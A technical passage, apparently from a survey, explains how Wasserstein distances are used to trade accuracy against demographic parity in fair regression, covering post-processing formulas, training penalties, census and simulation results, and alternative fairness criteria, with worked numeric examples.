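On both the W2 and U scales, the first reductions in unfairness lower accuracy only slightly, and the last ones lower it much more. Removing the first tenth of the W2 gap causes 1% of the accuracy loss that comes from removing the whole gap, and removing the last tenth causes 19%. The curve is much steeper near zero when plotted against U, because the last tenth of the gap is only the last hundredth of U. Its slope becomes infinite as U approaches zero, while the curve against W2 is a parabola with a finite slope.

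These are shares of the excess risk, and how large that risk is relative to the total error depends on the noise. If outcomes in the running example vary around f\* with variance 100, the mean squared error is 100 without a constraint, 107.75 with half the W2 gap and 131 with exact parity. If the noise variance is 1, the errors are 1, 8.75 and 32.

### Reaching a target with estimated models

The formulas assume that f\* is known. Chzhen and Schreuder also studied the case where it must be estimated from data. They proved that if an estimator reliably keeps unfairness below α U(f\*), its worst-case excess risk is at least the larger of two quantities: the error that any estimator would make without a fairness constraint, which shrinks as the sample grows, and (1 − √α)² U(f\*), which more data does not reduce.

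The trade-off has been worked out in full for one case, where the outcome is a linear function of normally distributed features plus a fixed offset for each group, such as a pay penalty, and the features have the same distribution in every group. The best partly fair predictor then keeps the slopes and shrinks the difference between each group's offset and the weighted average offset to √α times its original size. For p features, K groups and n people, the unavoidable statistical error is proportional to (p + K)/n times the noise variance.

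A developer might simply estimate the slopes and offsets and plug in the desired α. In simulations with 10 features, five groups and 500 people, repeated 50 times, this approach exceeded the permitted unfairness in almost half of the runs. This is about what one should expect, since the estimated offsets are as likely to be too far apart as too close together. Aiming for a smaller α than required kept the estimates consistently within the limit but also consistently increased the error. The safety margin in the theorem turned out to be too conservative, so Chzhen and Schreuder used a smaller one in the simulations, and their proof does not strictly cover the version they tested. Making the groups very unequal, with 5 people in the smallest and 250 in the largest, hardly changed the average results.

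They mix any base model's prediction with its corrected version in the proportions √α and 1 − √α. They tested this on the US Communities and Crime data. They used half of the data to train the base model, 30% to estimate the groups' distributions and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions of the split. The base models were a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar cases. The third method was the linear one with group offsets.

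The corrected random forest had lower error and lower unfairness than the other two methods along the whole curve. A better base model therefore improved the whole trade-off, and choosing α well cannot make up for a poor one. The linear method beat the corrected nearest-neighbour model at moderately low values of α, but it could not reach very low unfairness because it shifts each group's predictions up or down without changing the shape of their distribution. All three methods fit a model first and adjust it for fairness afterwards, so the experiment did not test methods that enforce fairness during training. The unfairness estimate averaged absolute gaps instead of squared ones, so the plotted curves need not follow the formula exactly.

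### Limits in absolute terms

A relative target doesn't cap the gap between groups at a fixed sum. With α = 1/4, a model whose groups are 1,000 dollars apart may keep a gap of 500, and a model whose groups are 20,000 apart may keep 10,000. Wang and colleagues solved the version with an absolute limit, which requires the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to be at most a tolerance ε. They allow W1, W2 or W∞.

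For two groups under squared loss, they split the problem into two parts. At each rank u, let Δ\*(u) be the original gap between the groups and Δ(u) the new one. The excess risk of the new predictions is

mean of (change in the weighted average at each rank)² + p_A p_B × mean of (Δ\*(u) − Δ(u))²

The fairness limit concerns only the gap. Changing the weighted average would add to the error and gain nothing, so the best rule leaves it where it is. The remaining task is to find the new gaps closest to the old ones that respect the limit, and the answer depends on the distance:

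- Under W2, multiply every gap by the same factor, ε divided by the original W2. This is the predictor g_α again, with √α equal to that factor.
- Under W1, subtract the same amount from every gap and set any gap smaller than that amount to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- Under W∞, leave every gap of at most ε alone and cut the others to ε, which is clipping.

Wang and colleagues proved that all three rules keep the order of people within each group. In the running example the gaps are 4, 10 and 16, and the averages at the three ranks are 12, 25 and 38. Limiting each distance to half of its original value gives:

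| Distance limited | Limit | New gaps | Scores in A | Scores in B | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 5.57 | 2, 5, 8 | 11, 22.5, 34 | 13, 27.5, 42 | 7.75 |
| W1 | 5 | 0, 4.5, 10.5 | 12, 22.75, 32.75 | 12, 27.25, 43.25 | 6.375 |
| W∞ | 8 | 4, 8, 8 | 10, 21, 34 | 14, 29, 42 | 5.67 |

The amount subtracted under W1 is 5.5, which reduces the gap of 4 to 0 and leaves an average gap of (0 + 4.5 + 10.5)/3 = 5. The excess risks are calculated from the changes in the gaps. Under W∞, for example, the gaps change by 0, 2 and 8, so the excess risk is a quarter of (0 + 4 + 64)/3.

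If the scores are salaries, the W1 rule closes the gap completely at the bottom and leaves the largest gap at the top. The W∞ rule leaves the gap at the bottom unchanged and narrows it only in the middle and at the top.

It is tempting to read the last column as a ranking in which W∞ is the cheapest form of fairness. But the three rules satisfy different requirements. Halving every gap halves all three distances at once, so the W2 solution already meets the other two limits. The best rule for W1 or W∞ can therefore never cost more than the W2 rule at the same fraction of the original distance, whatever the data. It costs less only by leaving more of the gap that the other distances measure:

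| Distance limited | Remaining W1 | Remaining W2 | Remaining W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 5 | 5.57 | 8 |
| W1 | 5 | 6.60 | 10.5 |
| W∞ | 6.67 | 6.93 | 8 |

If we hold the remaining W2 fixed, the order reverses. The W1 rule reaches a W2 of 6.60 with an accuracy loss of 6.375, while shrinking all gaps equally would reach the same W2 with a loss of about 5.15. The W∞ rule reaches a W2 of 6.93 with a loss of 5.67, compared with about 4.43 for equal shrinking. Each rule loses the least accuracy when unfairness is measured by its own distance, so the choice has to depend on the application. W∞ suits a promise that no two people of equal rank will be more than a certain sum apart, and W1 suits a limit on the average gap.

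With three or more groups, most of the simple formulas no longer apply. W∞ still has an explicit procedure. At each rank, it finds the best-placed interval of width ε and moves every group's value to the nearest point inside it. For W1 and W2, Wang and colleagues compute the solution numerically. Under squared loss, the weighted average at each rank still does not change.

### Simulations

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data for 2,000 people, split into two equal groups, with five correlated features. In one design, the groups had different intercepts and slopes, so the gap covered nearly all ranks. In the other, some people in one group got an extra 3 points, which widened the gap mainly in the upper tail. Both designs had a noise variance of 1. The researchers trained a random forest for each group on 40% of the data, learned the adjustment on another 30%, tested on the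 rest, and repeated everything 50 times.

With W2 and the broad gap, a tolerance of half the original distance removed almost half of the gap in the test data and caused about a quarter of the error increase of exact parity. This is the 25% in the table of prices above, so the formula held up well although f\* had to come from a random forest. The results for all three rules at half the original distance were:

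| Distance limited | Error, broad gap | Remaining gap | Error, gap in the upper tail | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1.555 | 1.02 | 1.716 | 1.27 |
| W2 | 1.549 | 1.07 | 1.752 | 1.38 |
| W∞ | 1.386 | 2.46 | 1.419 | 3.80 |

The errors are mean squared errors with standard errors of about 0.02, and each remaining gap is measured in the distance named in its row. W1 and W2 have indistinguishable errors in the first design, and W1 has a slightly lower error in the second. W∞ again appears to add little error, because the largest gap between two samples usually occurs among a few extreme predictions, so a limit of half that gap is loose for everyone else. In a typical run of the second design, clipping left about 62% of the ranks unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the distances.

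Another simulation split 3,000 people into three groups (20%, 30% and 50%) with average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5. The test error was 3.67 at exact parity, 1.78 when half the original W2 distance was allowed, and 1.14 with no constraint. Allowing half the distance therefore avoided 75% of the error that exact parity added, as the formula for two groups would suggest. The smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. With tight limits, the group with the highest outcomes was at the maximum permitted distance from both others. With limits above about a third of the original distance, only the gap between the highest and lowest groups still needed correcting.

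Wang and colleagues ran their study of census data and each simulation outside the two-group regressions only once, so small differences in these results could be due to chance.

### Incomes in California

The census study covers 207,019 adults with positive incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey for California. The base model predicts the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, occupation and working hours. The study uses race only to define the groups, not as a feature. The base model is gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

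Wang and colleagues first compared White adults with everyone else. Without an adjustment, the model's R² for log income was 0.5817. The W2 distance between the two groups' predictions was 0.19, or a difference of about 20% in predicted income between people at the same rank within their groups. Aiming for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap in the test data and lowered R² by 0.0078, or 1.3% of its value.

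The small loss of accuracy is expected. For two groups, exact parity adds p_A p_B W2² to the error, which here is at most 0.19²/4 ≈ 0.009 on the squared log scale, and log incomes vary much more than that. Anyone can calculate this before choosing a method. Because the added error grows with the square of W2, the result does not carry over to data in which the groups are far apart.

At 48% of the original distance, the model recovered about 61% of the accuracy lost under exact parity, while the formula predicts 73%. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the adjustment procedure rather than from fairness itself. The procedure replaces each prediction with a value looked up from an estimated rank, which slightly lowers accuracy even when the gap hardly changes. R² rose by about 0.0008 at the last step, where the tolerance stops binding and the software returns the original predictions.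 Without the loss from the lookup, the share recovered is about 69%.

The W1 and W2 rules gave almost identical results. W1 (0.187) and W2 (0.190) were so close that the gap must have been nearly the same at every rank, and subtracting a constant from such a gap is nearly the same as shrinking it.

The second comparison used 172,850 White, Black and Asian adults. White adults were about three quarters of this sample, but the largest gap at every tolerance was between Black and Asian adults. Comparing each minority only with the White majority would have missed it. Aiming for exact parity reduced the largest gap from 0.279 to 0.082 and lowered R² by 0.0099. Nearly 30% of the gap remained in new data, although the adjustment had closed it completely in the data used for fitting. A developer who has to prove compliance should measure the gap on people whose data were not used to fit the adjustment.

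Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the survey weights, so the results describe the sample and not the state. They also acknowledge that they entered categories such as occupation as numeric codes, which may have hurt the base model.

### The same frontier before training

The frontier also applies to methods other than post-processing. Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, measure unfairness by the average W2 distance between pairs of groups. They conclude that the best trade-off comes from moving the groups' prediction distributions along the shortest paths toward their barycenter. For two groups, this is the frontier of Chzhen and Schreuder. Xu and Strohmer call it linear, while Chzhen and Schreuder draw a convex curve, again because the units differ. In the running example, as W2 falls from 11.1 to 0, √R rises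 in a straight line from 0 to 5.57 and R follows a parabola.

Xu and Strohmer aimed to reach this frontier by transforming the features and outcomes once, so that any model later trained on them will be approximately fair. Post-processing, by contrast, must be repeated for every new model, and each person's group label must accompany their data until the final step. That is awkward if one organization prepares the data and another trains on it.

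Moving whole distributions in many dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the method uses only affine maps, which stretch, rotate and shift the data. These maps give every group the same averages, variances and correlations. If the data are normally distributed in each group, the groups' distributions then match completely. Otherwise differences in shape remain, such as a longer upper tail in one group. In the experiments, the affine version lost almost no accuracy relative to the exact barycenter. Moving the data only part of the way gives intermediate levels of fairness.

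Wherever the correction takes place, it treats people with equal scores differently if they belong to different groups. This conflicts with individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) examines which parts of the frontier satisfy it. A strict version limits the difference between two predictions to a fixed multiple of the difference in qualifications, so two equally qualified people must get the same prediction. Only the uncorrected end of the frontier can guarantee this. A looser version requires only that people within a set distance of each other get predictions within another set distance, and part of the frontier may satisfy it. In the running example, the two people with a score of 30 end up 13 points apart under exact parity but only 6.5 apart at α = 1/4.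 A tolerance of 7 points would rule out exact parity for this pair but allow the halfway correction.

### Parity at a few points

Another way to preserve accuracy is to require exact parity at only a few points in the distribution of predictions. European Union and UK pay-reporting rules use medians and quartiles, and lenders use particular cut-offs. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that a chosen share of each group's predictions fall at or below each of a few chosen values.

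Suppose we require in the running example that a third of each group scores 25 or less. Group B already meets this requirement. In A, only the middle third has to move, from 20 to just above 25. These people make up a sixth of the population, so the excess risk is about 5²/6 ≈ 4.2, compared with 31 for full parity. The gap of 16 at the top remains.

In general, the best rule gives each person the value that minimizes the squared change plus a penalty for each cut-off the value is at or below. The penalties differ between groups and can be negative. The algorithm tunes them on data without outcomes until the required share of each group falls at or below each cut-off. Predictions far from a cut-off don't move because crossing it would add more squared change than it would save in penalties, while those slightly on the wrong side move across. The predictions come from a grid of K possible values.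 With N people in the tuning data, the error in the shares is at most of the order of 1/√N + K²/N, regardless of the base model's quality. A finer grid makes the predictions more accurate but the shares less reliable, and Charpentier and colleagues suggest a K of about the cube root of N.

In 30 simulations of 4,000 people each, and on the crime data, matching the groups at three cut-offs generally changed predictions less than matching the whole distribution. This is expected because matching at three cut-offs is a weaker requirement, but it isn't guaranteed if the share that must fall below each cut-off is also fixed. For example, forcing one group to match the other's quartiles can require large changes to predictions when the two groups are far apart.

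Charpentier and colleagues prefer this approach to optimal transport partly because extreme predictions can distort Wasserstein distances. The main risk is that someone may choose cut-offs that hide a disparity elsewhere. This weakness led researchers to define parity over all thresholds. Charpentier and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen cut-offs and testing others. They add that small differences in score near a cut-off can greatly change the corrected prediction, which may create odd incentives.

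### The same frontier for a causal criterion

Counterfactual fairness requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution it would have had if they had belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* studies this criterion in a model where a hidden trait, such as a student's ability, is independent of the group and can be recovered from the data. Under these assumptions, the criterion amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of the trait. The geometric argument then applies separately at each value, and the best partly fair predictor is again √α f\* + (1 − √α) g\*, where g\* is now the best counterfactually fair predictor. Its loss of accuracy relative to f\* is again (1 − √α)² times that of g\*.

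Enforcing full fairness can reduce accuracy by quite different amounts under ordinary parity and under a causal criterion. In one simulation, ability raises the features in one group and lowers them in the other. Ordinary parity matches high values with high values, but the causal criterion has to match high values in one group with low values in the other. The root-mean-square error was 85 times the base model's with the barycenter method for ordinary parity and 101 times with the counterfactual method. These ratios are so large only because the simulation contains almost no noise. The counterfactual method removed the counterfactual unfairness, while the ordinary method left a quarter of it.

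On records of more than 21,000 US law students, both methods raised the error in predicting first-year grades by about 5%. The ordinary method left 8.8% of the base model's counterfactual unfairness, and the counterfactual method left 0.9%. But these figures depend on how the hidden trait is estimated. With a neural network as the estimator, the counterfactual method left 20% of the unfairness, and the ordinary method increased it more than sixteenfold. The formula for the frontier is exact once the criterion and the trait are fixed, but in this case the choice of estimator made much more difference than the choice of α could have.

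## How is a Wasserstein distance built into training?

Most of the methods described so far correct a model after it has learned to predict. An in-processing method instead adds the distance between the groups to the quantity that training minimizes:

average prediction loss + λ × D(predictions in A, predictions in B)

Here D is a Wasserstein distance or its square, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. As λ grows, the groups' predictions move closer together and usually become less accurate.

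### Where the gradient comes from

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps, each of which changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. It therefore needs to know how D responds when one prediction changes. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, work this out for squared W2. Take a person in group A with prediction z, and let T(z) be the prediction at the same rank in group B. If z rises by an amount ε that is too small to overtake anyone, all the pairings stay the same and W2² changes by

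(1/n_A) [(z + ε − T(z))² − (z − T(z))²] = (2/n_A)(z − T(z)) ε + ε²/n_A

where n_A is the number of people in A. The derivative is therefore (2/n_A)(z − T(z)). Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so each prediction moves toward its counterpart in the other group, and it moves faster the wider the gap. Because n_A is the size of the person's own group, members of a small group also move faster than members of a large one. For W1, the derivative is 1/n_A or −1/n_A, so the size of the gap makes no difference, only its direction.

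Suppose the six scores in the running example are the values of f\*, λ is 0.25 and the step size is 0.6. Each score then changes by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 times its derivative, in the opposite direction. The prediction loss has no effect on this step, because f\* already minimizes it on average.

| Rank within group | Score in A | Score in B | Derivative of W2² for A | Derivative of W2² for B | New score in A | New score in B |
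|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 14 | −2.67 | +2.67 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | −6.67 | +6.67 | 21 | 29 |
| Highest | 30 | 46 | −10.67 | +10.67 | 31.6 | 44.4 |

Every gap shrinks by a fifth, W2 falls from 11.1 to 8.9, and the excess risk rises from 0 to 1.24. In the next step, the prediction loss begins to oppose the penalty. For the middle person in A, the penalty raises the score by 0.8 and the loss lowers it by 0.2, so the score goes from 21 to 21.6. The two effects balance at 22.5 for A and 27.5 for B, where the gap is half its original size. The result is the predictor g_α with α = 1/4.

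If the loss is squared error and every prediction can move freely, the split of the excess risk in the previous section shows where such steps end. A penalty on W2² leaves a fraction p_A p_B/(p_A p_B + λ) of the gap at every rank. Varying λ traces the frontier, but no finite λ gives exact parity. A penalty on W1 reduces the gap at every rank by λ/(2 p_A p_B), or to zero if the gap is smaller than that. In the running example, λ = 2.75 subtracts 5.5, as in the earlier table, and λ = 8 is enough for exact parity.

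A real model can't move each person's prediction separately, because all the predictions depend on the same parameters. The penalty's gradient for a parameter sums the derivatives for each person's prediction, each multiplied by how much that prediction depends on the parameter. The penalty therefore acts mainly on features that differ between the groups. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, show this in a simulation of 10,000 borrowers with six features, one of which was higher on average in one group. As λ rose, that feature's coefficient shrank toward zero, while the others changed relatively little.

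### W1 in logistic regression

Jiang and colleagues used a W1 penalty in logistic regression, which predicts a probability by putting a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve. They penalize each group's distance to the groups' barycenter rather than the distance between pairs of groups, so each group has one target however many groups there are. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary logistic regression and start from its coefficients.
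2. Compute the barycenter of the groups' predicted probabilities.
3. Match each group's predictions to the barycenter by rank.
4. Take a gradient step on the loss plus the penalty, then return to step 3, recomputing the barycenter every so often.

The two lists matched in step 3 can have different lengths. For example, with two people and three target values, we can copy each person three times and each value twice, then pair the two resulting lists of six in order. The lower person is then matched two thirds to the lowest value and one third to the middle one. There are never more of these partial matches than the combined length of the two original lists, so the work after sorting grows in proportion to the data.

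In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues computed the barycenter only once, from the unconstrained model. The penalty therefore pulled the predictions toward a fixed target, essentially the one their post-processing method uses. Unlike in post-processing, the predictions can move only through changes to the logistic regression's coefficients, so they may not reach the target. Predictions close to 0 or 1 also move slowly, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there. The same small change in the weighted sum moves a prediction of 0.99 about a twenty-fifth as far as a prediction of 0.5.

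The group-aware version includes the group label as a feature. This lets the model raise or lower the weighted sum for a whole group, but not adjust each rank separately as the barycenter formula does. The group-blind version uses the label only to compute the penalty. One of the two versions had the lowest unfairness on each of the paper's four datasets.

Blindness limits what the gradient can do, because a blind model must give people with identical features the same prediction. Suppose the two people who score 30 in the running example, one at the top of A and the other in the middle of B, have identical features. W1 pulls the person in A up and the person in B down with equal force, so neither score changes. Squared W2 pulls harder on the person in A because the gap there is wider, so both scores rise, and the person in B moves further from their counterpart.

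### W2 in neural networks

A neural network usually learns from mini-batches, small random samples of the training data, and software computes the gradients automatically. Medina-Olivares and colleagues use this software to train a credit-risk model that adds a neural network to a linear formula. At each step, they sort the predicted default probabilities, compute W1 exactly from the sorted lists, and backpropagate through the calculation. This works because W1 has a derivative except where predictions tie or the gap between matched predictions is exactly zero.

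The same code can enforce other criteria. Medina-Olivares and colleagues compare the groups' whole distributions for parity, only the distributions of non-defaulters for equal opportunity, and the distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters separately for equalized odds. A rank correction at prediction time could not make the last two comparisons directly, because nobody knows then who will default.

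Risser, Gonzalez Sanz and colleagues (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, penalize squared W2 and supply the derivative themselves. In a continuous distribution one person has no weight, so they ask what happens to the distance when a little of the distribution moves from just below a prediction z to just above it. As Shilova and colleagues show when they repeat the derivation, the answer is again proportional to the difference between z and the value at the same rank in the other group:

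z − Q_B(F_A(z))

As before, F_A gives ranks in A and Q_B looks up values in B. Both can be stored as tables. For each person in the mini-batch, the method looks up the rank and then the value, and adds the result to the ordinary gradient. Risser and colleagues estimate the tables from more people than the mini-batch contains. One drawback is that the penalty bypasses the software that normally computes gradients automatically. According to the notes with the published code, *Train neural networks classifiers with Wasserstein-2 regularization to reduce algorithmic bias*, the developers tested the penalty only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that usually train neural networks.

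### W2 in boosted trees

Gradient boosting remains a standard choice for tabular data, which includes most data on salaries, loans and grades. It starts by predicting the average for everyone and adds one small decision tree at a time. Each tree sorts people into leaves and changes the prediction by the same amount for everyone in a leaf. The software calculates this amount from the first and second derivatives of the objective with respect to each person's prediction. Apart from a regularization term, the change is minus the sum of the first derivatives in the leaf divided by the sum of the second derivatives.

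Shilova and colleagues' OT-FairBoost adds λ times the first and second derivatives of W2² to these two numbers inside LightGBM, a boosting program. From the expansion above, these derivatives are (2/n_A)(z − T(z)) and 2/n_A for a person in A, and likewise for B. The trees split on the features but not on the group label, so the finished model is group-blind.

Trees cause a difficulty that the other two models mostly avoid, because people in the same leaf have the same prediction and the derivation assumed that a small change in one person's score would not alter the ranking. Suppose group A has the scores 15, 15 and 30, and group B still has 14, 30 and 46. If one of the tied people moves up slightly, they become the middle person in A and their counterpart is the 30 in B, so the derivative is (2/3)(15 − 30) = −10. If they move down slightly, they become the lowest and their counterpart is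 the 14, so the derivative is (2/3)(15 − 14) ≈ 0.67. These one-sided derivatives differ, so the ordinary derivative does not exist.

Shilova and colleagues always take the derivative for a small upward change in a prediction. They compute it with the same lookup as Risser and colleagues, T(z) ≈ Q_B(F_A(z)), which avoids building a full matrix of matches between the groups. In a simulation with 1,000 predictions per group, including ties, the derivatives were very close to those they got by nudging each prediction and recomputing the distance.

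They argue that the upward and downward derivatives converge as the data grow, but this is true only if the tied people become a negligible share of their group. If a leaf pattern always covers a tenth of the group, the upward derivative matches everyone in that tenth with the value at its top, however large the group is. In the small example, it gives each of the two tied people −10, or −20 in total, but the derivative for moving them together is (2/3)(1 − 15) ≈ −9.3. Smoothing the distributions would reduce this error, since a smoothed F_A gives tied people a rank nearer the middle of their block. Shilova and colleagues list a smoothing bandwidth among the settings they tune.

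The method also drops some second-order terms, which describe how one person's derivative changes when someone else's prediction moves:

- Between groups, it treats the other group's predictions as fixed while it builds each tree, and so sets these terms to zero.
- Within a group, the terms really are zero for people with different predictions. For tied people they are not well defined, and the method sets them to zero as well.

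Ignoring the terms between groups is a substantial simplification. For two people matched one to one in groups of equal size n, the missing term is −2/n, the same size as the terms the method keeps. If the penalty were the whole objective and each person had their own leaf, dividing the first derivative by the second would move everyone all the way to their counterpart's score. Group A would get 14, 30 and 46 and group B would get 10, 20 and 30, so the gap would be just as wide in the other direction. Boosting avoids this by taking only part of each step. Shilova and colleagues use a tenth, which in this example gives group A scores of 10.4, 21 and 31.6, the same as the gradient step in the table.

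For binary outcomes, the method multiplies the first and second derivatives by the slope of the sigmoid function, which is correct for the first derivative but only approximate for the second. Regression doesn't need this factor.

Boosting starts with the same prediction for everyone, so the distance is zero. It grows as the added trees give different people different predictions. Shilova and colleagues therefore track progress by dividing W2² by the sum of the two groups' variances. They find that this ratio falls during training, and falls further when λ is larger.

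### Choosing λ and retraining

A developer who uses a penalty chooses λ and finds out afterwards how large the gap is, whereas the post-processing methods of the previous section let the developer choose how much of the gap to keep. Even if the model could move each prediction freely, the same λ would have different effects in different populations. Under a W2² penalty with λ = 0.25, half the gap remains if the groups are equal in size, but only 26% remains if one group is a tenth of the population. For W1 with squared loss, the right λ also depends on the units, so a value tuned on salaries in dollars is wrong for salaries in cents.

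Each new λ generally requires training a new model. Medina-Olivares and colleagues used a grid of values from 0 to 4 and trained with ten different random seeds at each setting. Shilova and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of settings for each method, with λ between 0.1 and 20, and evaluated each by five-fold cross-validation, for a total of 500 fits per method and task. On a dataset of more than a million job advertisements, one run of OT-FairBoost took 243 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for LightGBM alone. Their version of the post-processing method of Le Gouic and colleagues took about as long as OT-FairBoost, at 245 seconds. But computing twenty points on the frontier would take OT-FairBoost about 80 minutes, whereas the post-processing method can produce them by mixing the original and corrected predictions, without retraining.

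Jiang and colleagues point out that stopping training early also controls the trade-off, which saves time because one run can give a whole curve. They recorded the model's error and unfairness every 100 steps in a run of 80,000 steps. Some of their settings put no weight on the prediction loss, so only the starting point and the stopping time preserve accuracy. The models along a training path are not guaranteed to be on the frontier. Risser and colleagues also save time with a procedure that tunes λ automatically, and they report that training can become unstable when λ is large.

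### Local minima

In a convex function, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps cannot get stuck in a worse one. Squared loss in a linear model is convex, but a Wasserstein penalty is not. In the example of tied scores above, W2² falls whether a tied person's score moves up or down, so the tie is a peak, which a convex function cannot have. Training may therefore end in different places depending on where it starts. Replacing the penalty with a strict limit on unfairness does not remove the problem. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, note that such constraints often make the problem non-convex and unsuitable for gradient descent, so in practice researchers usually loosen them.

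Medina-Olivares and colleagues test how close a trained model comes to the best achievable loss by solving the penalized problem again on a validation sample, letting each person's score vary freely. They then compare the model's loss with the lowest loss found at the same level of unfairness. This benchmark is a numerical approximation, and models of the chosen type may be unable to reach it. A large difference may therefore be due to a model that is too simple or to a poor local minimum.

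### Small batches

Mini-batches cause a different error. Suppose two groups have identical predictions, with half of each group at 10 and half at 20. The true distance is zero, but a random batch will rarely contain the same mix from both groups. The average W2² measured in a batch is:

| People per group in the batch | Average measured W2² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 8.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 |

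Averaging over many batches does not remove this error, because the measured distance is never negative. The error also biases the gradient. In this example, the model can reduce the measured distance by moving the scores of 10 and 20 closer together for everyone, which makes predictions less accurate and no fairer. It therefore helps to estimate the groups' distributions from more people than the mini-batch contains.

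Rychener and colleagues avoid the bias by using other distances. They prove that a squared L² distance and a squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups through averages over pairs of people, both allow unbiased gradients from small random batches. Their way of drawing batches biases the prediction loss, which they correct separately. However, the developer then controls a distance that, unlike the Wasserstein distance, cannot be read directly as a gap between people of equal rank.

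### Parity on new data

A low penalty on the training data does not guarantee a small gap among new people. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound for scores between 0 and 1. With two groups, about 112,000 people in each are enough, even in the worst case, to ensure with 95% probability that the true average W1 distance to the barycenter exceeds the measured one by no more than 0.05. This sample size does not depend on the model's number of parameters, but a flexible model can match the groups in the training sample by fitting noise. The bound therefore suits a model fixed in advance better than one trained with the penalty on the same data.

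The fairness bound for Chzhen and colleagues' rank correction holds for any base model, including one trained with a penalty. A developer who is allowed to use the group label at prediction time can therefore train with a penalty and then correct the remaining gap.

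## What are the alternatives to Wasserstein fair regression, and what trade-offs do they produce?

Other methods aim at parity without using a Wasserstein distance. They limit the gap in average predictions between groups, the correlation between predictions and the group label, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups' prediction distributions, or how much information the predictions contain about the group. How fast accuracy falls as fairness rises depends on which of these the developer limits.

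### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, look at pairs made up of one person from each group. Their individual penalty is the average over all such pairs of

d(y_i, y_j) (g_i − g_j)²

where g_i and g_j are the two predictions and d is a weight that shrinks as the two actual outcomes move apart. Their group penalty averages d × (g_i − g_j) without the square and squares the result at the end. Under the group penalty, a pair in which the model favours A can therefore cancel out a pair in which it favours B.

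Because d gives most weight to pairs with similar outcomes, neither penalty aims at demographic parity. A perfect predictor has a small penalty even if the groups' outcomes differ widely. Parity comes in only if d is constant, and then only in a weak form, since the group penalty becomes the squared difference in average predictions. With d = 1 it is 10² = 100 in the running example. The individual penalty with d = 1 is

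(difference in averages)² + variance in A + variance in B

or 100 + 66.7 + 170.7 ≈ 337. At the exactly fair predictions of 12, 25 and 38 in both groups, the difference in averages disappears but the penalty is still 225. Only a constant prediction reduces it to zero.

Both penalties are convex in the coefficients of a linear or logistic model, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can with a Wasserstein penalty. Berk and colleagues use them to compute a "price of fairness", which is the lowest error a model can have with at most a fraction α of the unconstrained model's penalty, divided by the unconstrained model's error. That error includes the noise in the outcomes, so the same loss of accuracy raises the ratio less when outcomes are hard to predict.

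Berk and colleagues drew trade-off curves for six datasets. Two had continuous outcomes (crime rates and prison sentences) and four had binary ones (income above 50,000 dollars, reoffending, credit default and passing the bar exam). The curves differed a lot between datasets. For the individual penalty, error rose at a roughly constant rate as unfairness fell on four datasets. On the reoffending and credit data, error barely rose for most of the reduction in unfairness, then rose steeply. Fitting a separate model to each group, which uses the group label, barely improved most of the curves, even though separate models can do everything a single model can. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which led cross-validation to choose stronger ordinary regularization for the separate models.

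The same regularization may distort the curves where the fairness weight is high. As that weight grew, the models converged to a constant prediction on every dataset. The individual penalty makes this unavoidable, but the group penalty does not, because it is zero for any linear model whose coefficients satisfy a single linear equation. Ordinary regularization, which shrinks all the coefficients, also grew with the fairness weight, so the published curves probably overstate the accuracy loss that strict group fairness requires.

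### Equal averages

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression under constraints of this kind. One of their constraints requires equal average predictions across groups. In a linear model this is one linear equation in the coefficients, so the best model has an exact formula. Another requires equal average residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. The two constraints conflict when the groups' average outcomes differ. If people in group B earn 10 more on average, the first constraint removes that gap from the predictions, while the second requires the model to keep it.

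Calders and colleagues also estimate the probability that people with given explanatory attributes belong to each group, and use it to separate out the part of the gap that those attributes justify. *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* (2020) also addresses the problem that a plain constraint on averages removes both justified and unjustified differences.

If a predictor may use the group label, equal averages have a closed-form frontier too. The cheapest way to narrow the difference in averages is to move everyone in a group by the same amount. If the difference starts at Δ and a share k of it remains, the excess risk is

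p_A p_B (1 − k)² Δ²

This is the same parabola as for W2, because both gaps are in the units of the predictions.

The weakness of matching only the averages is that the spreads stay unequal. In the earlier example with normal distributions (mean 40 and standard deviation 6 in A, mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in B), moving both averages to 45 adds 25 to the error, 86% of the 29 that exact parity adds. Yet 6.7% of B and only 0.6% of A then have predictions above 60, and the same shares have predictions below 30. People in B are therefore still about eleven times as likely to get a very high or very low prediction.

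### Correlation and kernels

With two groups, zero correlation between the prediction and the group label means that both groups have the same average prediction. A limit that allows some correlation doesn't set a fixed limit on the gap between the averages, because correlation divides that gap by the overall spread of the predictions. A model can lower the correlation by spreading out its predictions without narrowing the gap.

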